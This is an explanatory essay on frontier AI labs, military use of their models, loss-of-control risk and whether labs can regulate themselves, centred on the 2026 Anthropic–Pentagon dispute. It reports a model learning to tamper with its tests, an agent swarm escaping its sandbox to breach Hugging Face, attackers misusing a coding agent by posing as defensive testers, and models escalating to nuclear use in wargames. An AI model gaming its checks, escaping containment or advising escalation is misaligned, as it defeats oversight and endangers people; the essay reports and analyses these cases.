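# Military use and loss of control of frontier AI, and whether the labs can regulate themselves

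## The companies, the two worries and the argument that links them

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They sell these models to the public, businesses and armed forces, and several of their leaders have warned that people could lose control of what the companies are building. In the United States, the companies manage the dangers of military use and loss of control largely through promises they wrote themselves. During 2026 it became a live political question whether those promises are enough or government has to regulate.

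### Labs, models and agents

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The cutoff is partly a matter of convention, and two bills in the US House of Representatives set it differently. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers whose training runs exceed 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act instead sets two financial tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Training must cost over $100 million in computing, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

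Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI companies should themselves be counted among the risks of AI, because they control large data centres, train the frontier models, know best how to use them and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He found it "somewhat awkward" to say this in his position (Axios, *Anthropic's warning to the world*, 2026).

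A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. Engineers track progress with perplexity, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. A perplexity of 10 means that its predictions are about as good as a guess among ten equally likely words. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task such as repairing a faulty program, a person or another program grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. A model that scores points when software passes its tests may learn to repair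 the software or to tamper with the tests. Researchers call it misalignment when a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend.

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal. It runs a command, reads the result and runs the next one, often with no person checking in between, so its mistakes can affect the outside world directly, whereas a chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and entered the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Ramos's *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* says this incident prompted the calls for a slowdown that followed.

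The test involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the model is ever released, and it starts long before customers get access. Labs do this partly to find out what a model can do before outsiders can use it. They also do it because the newest model is often the best programmer and research assistant available, and it can help build its successor. If that process ever ran without human involvement, it would be full recursive self-improvement.

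A model deployed only inside a company can affect outsiders before any of them can use it. At the end of November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

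### Two worries

The first worry is that armed forces will use frontier models to plan, direct or carry out attacks, harming people who had no say in how a lab built or sold the model. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

Military use of frontier AI is already happening, while loss of control in the full sense is still a prediction. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the dispute since then has been over which uses are acceptable and who decides. The failures of control observed so far are containment failures, in which an AI system acts outside the environment or permissions it was given, whether or not people can still stop it. The Hugging Face breach was a serious containment failure, but it ended, and OpenAI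 still runs its own systems. The incident alone does not show whether it was an early, mild case of loss of control or a security accident of a kind that engineers learn to prevent.

Even lab leaders who take the prediction seriously give different accounts of what it depends on. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. In his view, doing this work well can make the risk very small. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman add that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

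### Three kinds of regulation

The safety of a passenger aircraft can be regulated in three ways. Under self-regulation, the manufacturer writes its own safety rules, inspects its own work and decides whether a fault is serious enough to ground the plane. Under regulation by contract, the airline buying the plane sets conditions in the purchase agreement, such as a standard for the engines. The airline can sue to enforce those conditions, but it can also waive them, and the people who live under the flight path are not a party to the agreement. Under government regulation, a public authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, sets standards for every manufacturer, certifies a design before it carries passengers and can ground a fleet even if both the manufacturer and the airline object.

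Real industries mix these. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear firms set up an institute through which experts from each firm inspect the other firms. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), written by a member of that institute's advisory board, distinguishes two jobs of regulation: learning about new risks, which the institute does well, and imposing binding rules and penalties. It also counts aviation among the industries that partly regulate themselves, and attributes their good behaviour less to altruism than to fear of disaster and of heavier state regulation.

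Frontier AI is governed by a mix of voluntary commitments, contracts and binding rules. The labs' voluntary commitments are safety promises that no public authority can enforce as such. Contracts govern military sales, and a military customer may insist on "any lawful use", a standard that lets it use a model for whatever the law permits, with no extra limits set by the company. The government is a buyer in such a deal, which is a different role from regulator even when one government has both. Binding federal rules are the scarcest of the three in the United States. Amodei has been asking for them, and in June 2026 he called for AI to be regulated like cars, aeroplanes and drugs, with the aviation authority as a model. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) treated his call with suspicion, arguing that the industry welcomes regulation as long as the industry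 has designed it.

### The argument

The general case for government regulation has five premises.

1. Frontier labs supply military uses whose harms fall on others.
2. Frontier labs may lose control of the systems they build.
3. The labs would bear only part of the resulting harm.
4. Voluntary commitments give way when they become costly.
5. Government rules would bind better, at an acceptable cost.

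Therefore government should regulate the frontier labs.

Few people defend the whole argument in one place. A letter to the Senate, published on 16 September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), comes close. Its signatories, who include Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, ask Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set enforceable safety standards. They object that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. They base their case on the summer's incidents and on whistleblowers, and don't mention military sales. They can leave those out because the premises about military use and loss of control don't depend on each other. Someone who thinks loss of control is a fantasy can still reach the conclusion from military use, and people who disagree about military use can agree about loss of control.

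If others bear most of the harm from a disaster, a lab has too little incentive to prevent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution would cost a lab $1 billion and cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by five percentage points. The precaution is worth $5 billion to society, so the lab ought to take it. But if the lab would pay for only a tenth of the damage, the precaution is worth only $0.5 billion to the lab, which would lose money by taking it. Limited liability, which caps shareholders' losses at what they invested, makes this worse for the largest disasters, because the owners pay nothing for damage beyond the company's value. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, limited liability is tolerable only where insurance, compensation or regulation addresses the harm to others, and no fund can compensate for a catastrophe on the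 scale the labs themselves describe. In the military case, the lab avoids paying for a simpler reason, which is that the victims of an attack can seldom sue the company that supplied the model.

The next step in the argument is that competition leads companies to break their promises. A company will keep a commitment as long as doing so hurts its business less than breaking it would, and a less careful rival increases that harm. OpenAI reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs held to comparable standards. The example illustrates the competitive pressure, but it is also evidence against the argument, since OpenAI did pause.

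The last premise requires government to be better at binding companies than they are at binding themselves, and not ruinously expensive, but it does not require government to be wise. It applies differently to the two worries, because government is an outsider to the lab on loss of control but the customer on military use. Rules on military use would therefore have to restrain the state's own purchases, and a defender of the argument has to explain which part of the state would enforce them.

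Each premise has its opponents:

1. On military harms, hardly anyone denies the sales; defenders answer that the models also protect people, and OpenAI lists stronger national security among the benefits of AI.
2. On loss of control, President Trump has dismissed the warnings as a "HOAX", as The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) notes.
3. On who pays, the lawyer Lina Khan, in *Slippery slop*, replies that product liability and negligence law already apply to the labs and that executives can be personally liable.
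4. On voluntary commitments, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy good practices to win recruits and customers, and a writer in City Journal calls self-regulation the path with the best prospects.
5. On government rules, the White House adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the shaping of rules by the regulated firms to their own advantage, while Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, argues that no single jurisdiction can constrain what AI capabilities exist.

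Someone can reject a premise and still accept the conclusion. Khan thinks existing law has more force than the executives admit, and she still wants Congress to legislate. Amodei believes in the Race to the Top, but Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". In an October interview, Altman favoured a "lighter touch" and said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Much of the dispute over regulation is about what counts as "acceptable" in the fifth premise.

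### The position at the start of December 2026

On 30 November the leaders of several labs asked for different kinds of limits within hours of one another. Amodei wanted a statute: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Altman and Brockman argued for standards shared by all the labs, and said less about who would enforce them. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

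In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump that relied mainly on internal and external auditors. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

There was no federal statute on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced on 23 July, were still pending. Some states had passed laws, and members of Congress had not agreed on whether a federal law should override them. The Democrats had won both chambers in November and were due to take over in January, with AI a high priority. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found several bills and drafts in circulation, some of them bipartisan, but no clear consensus on which ideas could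 make it into a final law.

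## What counts as weaponization of a general-purpose AI model

Whether frontier labs' sales to armed forces lead to harm to others depends on how the armed forces use the models. Weaponization is the use of an AI model to plan, direct or carry out attacks, or to build the means for them. It includes an officer using a chatbot to choose a building to bomb, which may kill the people inside, but not a soldier using one to write a leave request, which endangers nobody. The word is used more broadly in public debate, and people who disagree about whether a lab has weaponized its model are often talking about different activities.

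### Five activities under one name

Armed forces can use AI for office and logistics work, such as summarising regulations or forecasting demand for spare parts. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) access to commercial models. He said staff could "conduct deep research, format documents and even analyze video or imagery." Formatting documents is not weaponization, but analysing imagery may be if the analyst is looking for something to attack.

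A model used for intelligence analysis and target selection might summarise intercepted messages, compare them with drone pictures and propose places to strike. It helps to plan the attack without firing any weapons, and an officer decides whether to strike.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons predate language models. Since the 1970s, warships have carried radar-guided guns that fire at incoming missiles on their own, because a missile would arrive before a sailor could approve each shot. A frontier model normally runs in a data centre and is far too large for a small drone's onboard computer, so it is more likely to write the drone's software or send it orders.

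Offensive cyber operations break into other people's computers to spy, disrupt or destroy. An AI agent can carry out such an attack itself, because the terminal and network connection it uses for ordinary work are also tools that intruders use.

Misuse by outsiders covers criminals, terrorists and foreign intelligence services that use a model in violation of the lab's terms. Their actions may be identical to a military operation, except that the lab never agreed to them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, by presenting the work to the model as defensive testing. For Anthropic this was misuse, even though the attackers were carrying out an intelligence operation.

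The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, reaches only some of these activities.

| Activity | Who decides to attack | Weaponization? | Does Directive 3000.09 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and logistics work | No attack takes place | No | No |
| Intelligence analysis and target selection | An officer, using the model's output | Yes, when it serves an attack | Only where the software is part of a weapon system |
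| Autonomous weapons | A person activates the weapon, which then selects targets | Yes | Yes |
| Offensive cyber operations | A person, or an agent within a task a person set | Yes | No |
| Misuse by outsiders | The criminal or foreign service | Yes, when it serves an attack | No |

### What the Pentagon's directive requires and leaves open

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Engaging a target means using force against it. A weapon that a human supervisor can stop still counts as autonomous if it can attack without the supervisor's approval.

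A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks only a single target or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. An operator who fires a missile at a particular formation of tanks has selected the target. If the operator instead sends the missile to look for any tank of a certain model, the missile selects the target and is therefore an autonomous weapon.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that these definitions depend mainly on the role of the human operator rather than the device's sophistication. It also notes that international forums have no agreed definition. In September 2026 a United Nations group of government experts came closer to one, agreeing to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator.

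The directive's central rule is that designers must leave the people who command and operate a weapon room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when it uses force. It never defines "appropriate", but it does attach procedures to the phrase:

- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or ask for more input.
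- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and know how to switch functions on and off.
- Lawyers must review the weapon for consistency with the law of war.
- Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military puts it to use.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior approval, nor do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirement for urgent military need.

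Nothing in this list sets a minimum decision time or requires a person to approve each target. Under the directive's wording, a commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. When the 2023 version came out, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the directive also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

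Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguous phrase from the 2012 version. Loose wording has a practical purpose, because a gun that shoots down missiles needs different checks from a drone that hunts people. The United States also had a diplomatic stake in the wording. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations and says that changing it would have been very significant.

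DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review or would do so. The public therefore knows the procedure but not what level of judgment the reviewers have accepted as appropriate. If outsiders could see how officials apply this flexible standard, it could acquire a definite meaning, as legal standards do when courts publish their judgments.

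The directive also covers less than its reputation suggests. It excludes cyber capabilities and mines. It binds only the Department of Defense, so, as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out, it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border forces.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement.

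### Maven, the Iran war and the officer who approves

Project Maven began in April 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use AI in military work, at first to identify objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of it, gathers images, sensor readings and reports in one place. It supports the kill chain, the military's term for the steps of finding, choosing and striking a target. A language model inside such a system can summarize reports, answer an officer's questions about a location or draft a list of candidate targets, while officers make the decisions and other equipment fires the weapons.

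Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, and software that only informs officers' decisions probably isn't a weapon system at all, so the senior review does not apply to it. CSIS proposes updating the definition of a weapon system so that the software kill chain counts as one in its own right. This makes sense because if the model's summary leaves out that a building now houses a clinic, the officer may never learn it, and the mistake happens before anyone exercises judgment. But it is hard to decide where the definition should stop, because maps and radios also shape what officers know. CSIS also wants armed forces to build such software into their doctrine and training, so it is not only asking for more restraint. Whether or not the software counts as a weapon system, a model that helps to choose targets is helping to plan attacks.

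The 2026 war with Iran provided an officially confirmed case. In June, court filings disclosed that a government version of xAI's Grok had run inside the Maven Smart System during operations against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system had supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. A statement in court is better evidence than an anonymous leak, but the Justice Department was fighting a lawsuit over a data centre at the time, which may have given the government a reason to stress how useful Grok had been. Stanley's figures are for the whole system, so they don't show what Grok contributed or how many of the targets the military would have struck without it.

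The figures come to one target about every three minutes, day and night. That rate alone cannot show whether human review was careful, because the time available for each target depends on how many people were checking. One officer reviewing every target in turn would have had about three minutes for each, while forty officers on duty at all times would have had almost two hours. Planners may also have examined many of the sites before the war began.

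A strike during the war hit a girls' school, and some people speculated that AI had caused it. That is unproven, and an out-of-date database can cause the same mistake without any AI. To establish that AI was responsible, investigators would need records showing that a model proposed or endorsed the site, what information it used, and what the officers checked before approving the strike.

Suppose, though, that an officer has only seconds to approve each target the software proposes. On paper, a person has still selected the target. In a hypothetical case, the software proposes 1,000 targets, and 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 40 of the errors, so ten wrong strikes go ahead. A reviewer who has a few seconds for each target and has learned that the software is usually right catches only five, so 45 go ahead. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion automation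 bias. The records would show human approval for every strike in both cases, so a rule that requires only human approval would treat them the same.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons has the same weakness. According to Just Security, an online forum on national security law, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only armed forces' doctrine and policy limit them to semi-autonomous use. Commanders could make one autonomous by changing an instruction, without modifying the weapon itself.

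### Models that find software flaws

Cyber capability is harder to classify because attack and defence begin with the same work. For instance, a model reads a program's code, identifies a part that may accept more data than it has room to store, and sends an oversized input that crashes the program. A defender would then write a patch to fix the flaw, while an attacker would write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of the computer. Exploits can also help defenders, since companies repair a flaw faster once someone has proved it is dangerous. Patches can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack computers that have not been updated.

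Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are both good enough at cyber work that the companies restrict them. Anthropic first offered Mythos to selected organisations for defensive work. OpenAI says that the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and it reserves the full capabilities for a small group of testers. The same request may come from a bank protecting its own systems or from a criminal using the model as a weapon against the bank, so the lab has to find out who is asking and whether they have permission to test the system.

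Whether a general-purpose AI model counts as a weapon depends on who uses it, against what target and with what permission, so inspecting the model alone cannot settle the question. This makes it hard for a government to write a single rule for a model, as it can for a missile. It also gives a lab unusual influence for a supplier, because the lab can refuse individual requests after the sale.

### How the companies' own rules moved

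The labs once said in their published policies which military uses they prohibited, and several of them changed those rules within a few years. Google was an early supplier to Project Maven. After employees protested, it announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, and it published AI principles. These ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people." They did not ban military customers, and Google said at the time that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

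Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare", which on its face kept an army from using the model even for payroll. On 10 January 2024, the company replaced it with a shorter policy that no longer mentioned the military but still told users not to "develop or use weapons". OpenAI said that some national security work, such as securing software against attack, fitted its mission. The change allowed office work and cyber defence without formally permitting weapons, but it also removed the clearer of the two prohibitions. By December 2024, OpenAI had announced a partnership with Anduril, a defence manufacturer, on systems that counter drones. Meta had opened its Llama models to US national security agencies a month earlier.

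Google went further than OpenAI, which had dropped its ban on military customers but kept its ban on weapons. On 4 February 2025, Google removed the section of its principles that listed what it would not build, including weapons. It replaced the section with a promise of human oversight and of alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights." The company argued that democracies should lead in AI development.

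The Pentagon signed agreements with four labs later in 2025. OpenAI's contract was for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains," according to the Pentagon's announcement. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 the department adopted a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and lost its contract. Google signed a deal for classified work in April 2026, less than eight years after it withdrew from Maven.

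The companies could make all of these changes by editing a web page, and no law required them to consult anyone. The changes were not necessarily wrong, since Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime and the models had become far more useful. But a limit gives little assurance to the people it protects if the company can withdraw it whenever its view of the world changes.

### Simulated crises

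Researchers have used simulations to study how models behave in a military crisis. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented nations, with language models making each nation's decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) recounts that most of the models in these games escalated, some fell into arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were more aggressive. The models in these early experiments are now several generations old.

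Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a much longer game in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). In his tournament, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

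Nuclear pressure rarely worked. Opponents stepped down after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes signals and threats as well as use, and after 18 percent of actions at or above the threshold of tactical nuclear use. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. No model ever gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit and lost all of them, but it became far more aggressive in games with a deadline and won 75 percent of those. A safety test without deadlines would therefore have understated how aggressive it could be.

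Some of this aggression came from the design of the game. Every game ended with a winner. The instructions gave one of the two leaders a risk-tolerant, unpredictable character, and one scenario described a rising power whose opportunity might not come again. Random "accidents" replaced a player's choice with a more escalatory one, and 86 percent of games had at least one accident. A model that played aggressively under these conditions may have been playing the role it was given.

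Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked models single questions instead of running a long game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Inserting different countries and extra sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts, and eight models answered each prompt five times, for 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

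The share of nuclear choices ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models, and nearly all of GLM's were threats. Gemini had the highest rate of actual nuclear use, at 1.9 percent of its responses, but also the highest rate of no escalation, at 58 percent. Seven of the eight models picked nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. When a model was given the same prompt five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. Some disagreement was likely because the researchers shuffled the answer options and used a setting that adds some randomness, but a single answer is still poor evidence of what a model tends to recommend.

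Neither experiment shows how a model would behave in a real headquarters. In Payne's game the models played national leaders, and in the benchmark they recommended one option from a fixed list, whereas a military would more plausibly use a model to prepare summaries and options for staff who have other sources of information. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A short text about a crisis also resembles a game or a novel, and a model may respond to it as one. Because of these differences, models could behave more safely in real use than in the simulations, but they could also be more dangerous, since a headquarters has corrupted data and users who press for the answer they want. The models' inconsistency is more likely to carry over to real use. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt,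 or just running it again, changed models' decisions, so an officer who asked for advice twice could get different answers.

### For and against supplying armed forces

The deterrence argument is that a government is less likely to start a war it expects to lose, so better weapons held by the right governments can prevent fighting. Hegseth added an argument about speed when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The article also reports that Ukraine, which had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia, turned to cheap drones that by one estimate account for about 70 percent of Russian casualties. This is strong evidence that cheap unmanned weapons can help a smaller country resist an invader,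 but weaker evidence for putting frontier models into weapons, because people have piloted most of those drones remotely.

Defenders of military sales also argue that armed forces will buy AI from somebody. They expect that if the more careful labs in democracies refuse, less careful ones will take the contracts, and authoritarian states will go on building their own AI. The Pentagon did have other suppliers when it fell out with Anthropic. The defenders' argument is a good one against a single lab leaving the market, but it is little help in deciding what limits the remaining suppliers should have to observe. If anything, it favours a rule that applies to all of them, since a refusal by one lab changes only which company gets the money.

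The most attractive argument is that AI could reduce mistakes. Software does not get tired, panic or want revenge, and it can check a proposed target against more records than a person could read. But even with a lower error rate, total errors can rise if there are more strikes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 4 percent of 500 strikes hit the wrong target without AI, and that AI halves the rate but makes 2,000 strikes possible. Wrong strikes rise from 20 to 40. Supporters can answer that the faster campaign may end the war sooner and save lives overall, which could be true in some wars and not others. Figures on errors would help settle the question, but armed forces rarely publish them.

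Critics worry most about speed and escalation. A commander who fears that the enemy's software will act first has less time to check whether an alarm is false. The simulations also give a weak reason to doubt that a model would advise waiting.

They also ask who is responsible for a wrongful death. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that an autonomous weapon could commit an atrocity for which nobody is fairly to blame, because the machine cannot bear responsibility and the people involved did not choose the act. The usual reply is that a commander who releases a weapon is responsible for releasing it, and the directive places duties on everyone who authorises, directs or operates one. A language model in the targeting system involves more people. The lab trained the model, a contractor connected it to military data and an officer approved the output, and each can blame the others. The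 Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional education, has published draft procedures for individual units on command responsibility in AI targeting, but official doctrine is still to come.

Of the critics' worries, pressure to cut testing is the easiest to document. In a June memorandum, Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect troops, allies and partners if a new directive shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The autonomous command also has a tight timetable. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 30 November targets initial operations by 1 October 2027.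 Under the memo, if Congress does not pass the legislation the command needs, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

Testers may still be thorough on a fast timetable, and delay can leave soldiers fighting with worse equipment. Just Security treats the coming update as a chance to tighten the directive's definitions. But general-purpose models are hard to test on any timetable. The 2023 directive requires the military to retest a weapon's software after changes, which suits a missile whose program stays the same for years. A lab may replace its best model several times in one year, so a military that fully tested every version would often be using an old one, and commanders would have a constant reason to ask for less testing.

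## Who decides how a military may use a model

A general-purpose model can process payroll and also propose targets, so somebody has to decide which military uses are acceptable. The lab can decide through its usage policy, the list of permitted and forbidden uses that customers accept along with the model. The lab and the military can also agree on the uses in a contract, or a legislature can decide for everyone by law. On 27 February 2026, without involving Congress, the US government punished one lab for the limits in its usage policy and reached an agreement with another.

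### Anthropic's two refusals

Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security work. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

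The Pentagon accepted both limits at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and chose it as one of the four labs for its July 2025 agreements. Anthropic could not technically enforce the limits, since it could not read the military's prompts or switch off a model it had delivered. Anthropic, the lab that resisted the Pentagon, had also left almost all decisions about targets to the military. When Bloomberg asked Amodei in June 2026 about the strike on a girls' school in Iran, he said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude for it, and that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

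In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth turned this request into a general rule. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that his strategy memo gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. He also told staff to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He reasoned that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment".

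Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Amodei argued that AI makes surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". An agency may, for instance, be able to buy an American's location history and shopping records lawfully from a data broker. No agency had the staff to combine such records into a profile of every citizen, but a model could do it cheaply. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. Better models would weaken that objection but make the surveillance problem worse.

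Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic had not agreed by then, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat treated Claude as essential, although the first treated it as too dangerous to use. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept.

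The next afternoon, Trump said on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

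The formal determination followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo that described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the memo. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract: "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's case against a company veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." The accusation has a serious argument about democracy behind it. Americans elect the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that pays for them, and they can vote both out after a bad war. If the military may do only what its suppliers approve of, lab executives whom voters did not elect and cannot remove control part of the country's defence. Even people who approve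 of Amodei's scruples have reason to worry about this, because another executive might withhold a model from a peacekeeping mission if he disliked the cause.

Commanders also need to know before a battle what their equipment will do. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. If drones approached a base at night and the officer on duty was unsure whether the software that could stop them counted as lethal autonomous warfare, the officer could not wait for a company lawyer to decide. The military also has thousands of suppliers, and if each attached its own moral conditions, planners would have to reconcile them all before every operation.

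The Pentagon's lawyers also made an argument about trust, telling Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A buyer who cannot fully inspect a product has to trust its maker, and may reasonably hesitate to trust one that is publicly fighting the buyer's policy. Thayer (2026) gives a moderate version of the Pentagon's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a mission-critical vendor reserving control over lawful military uses.

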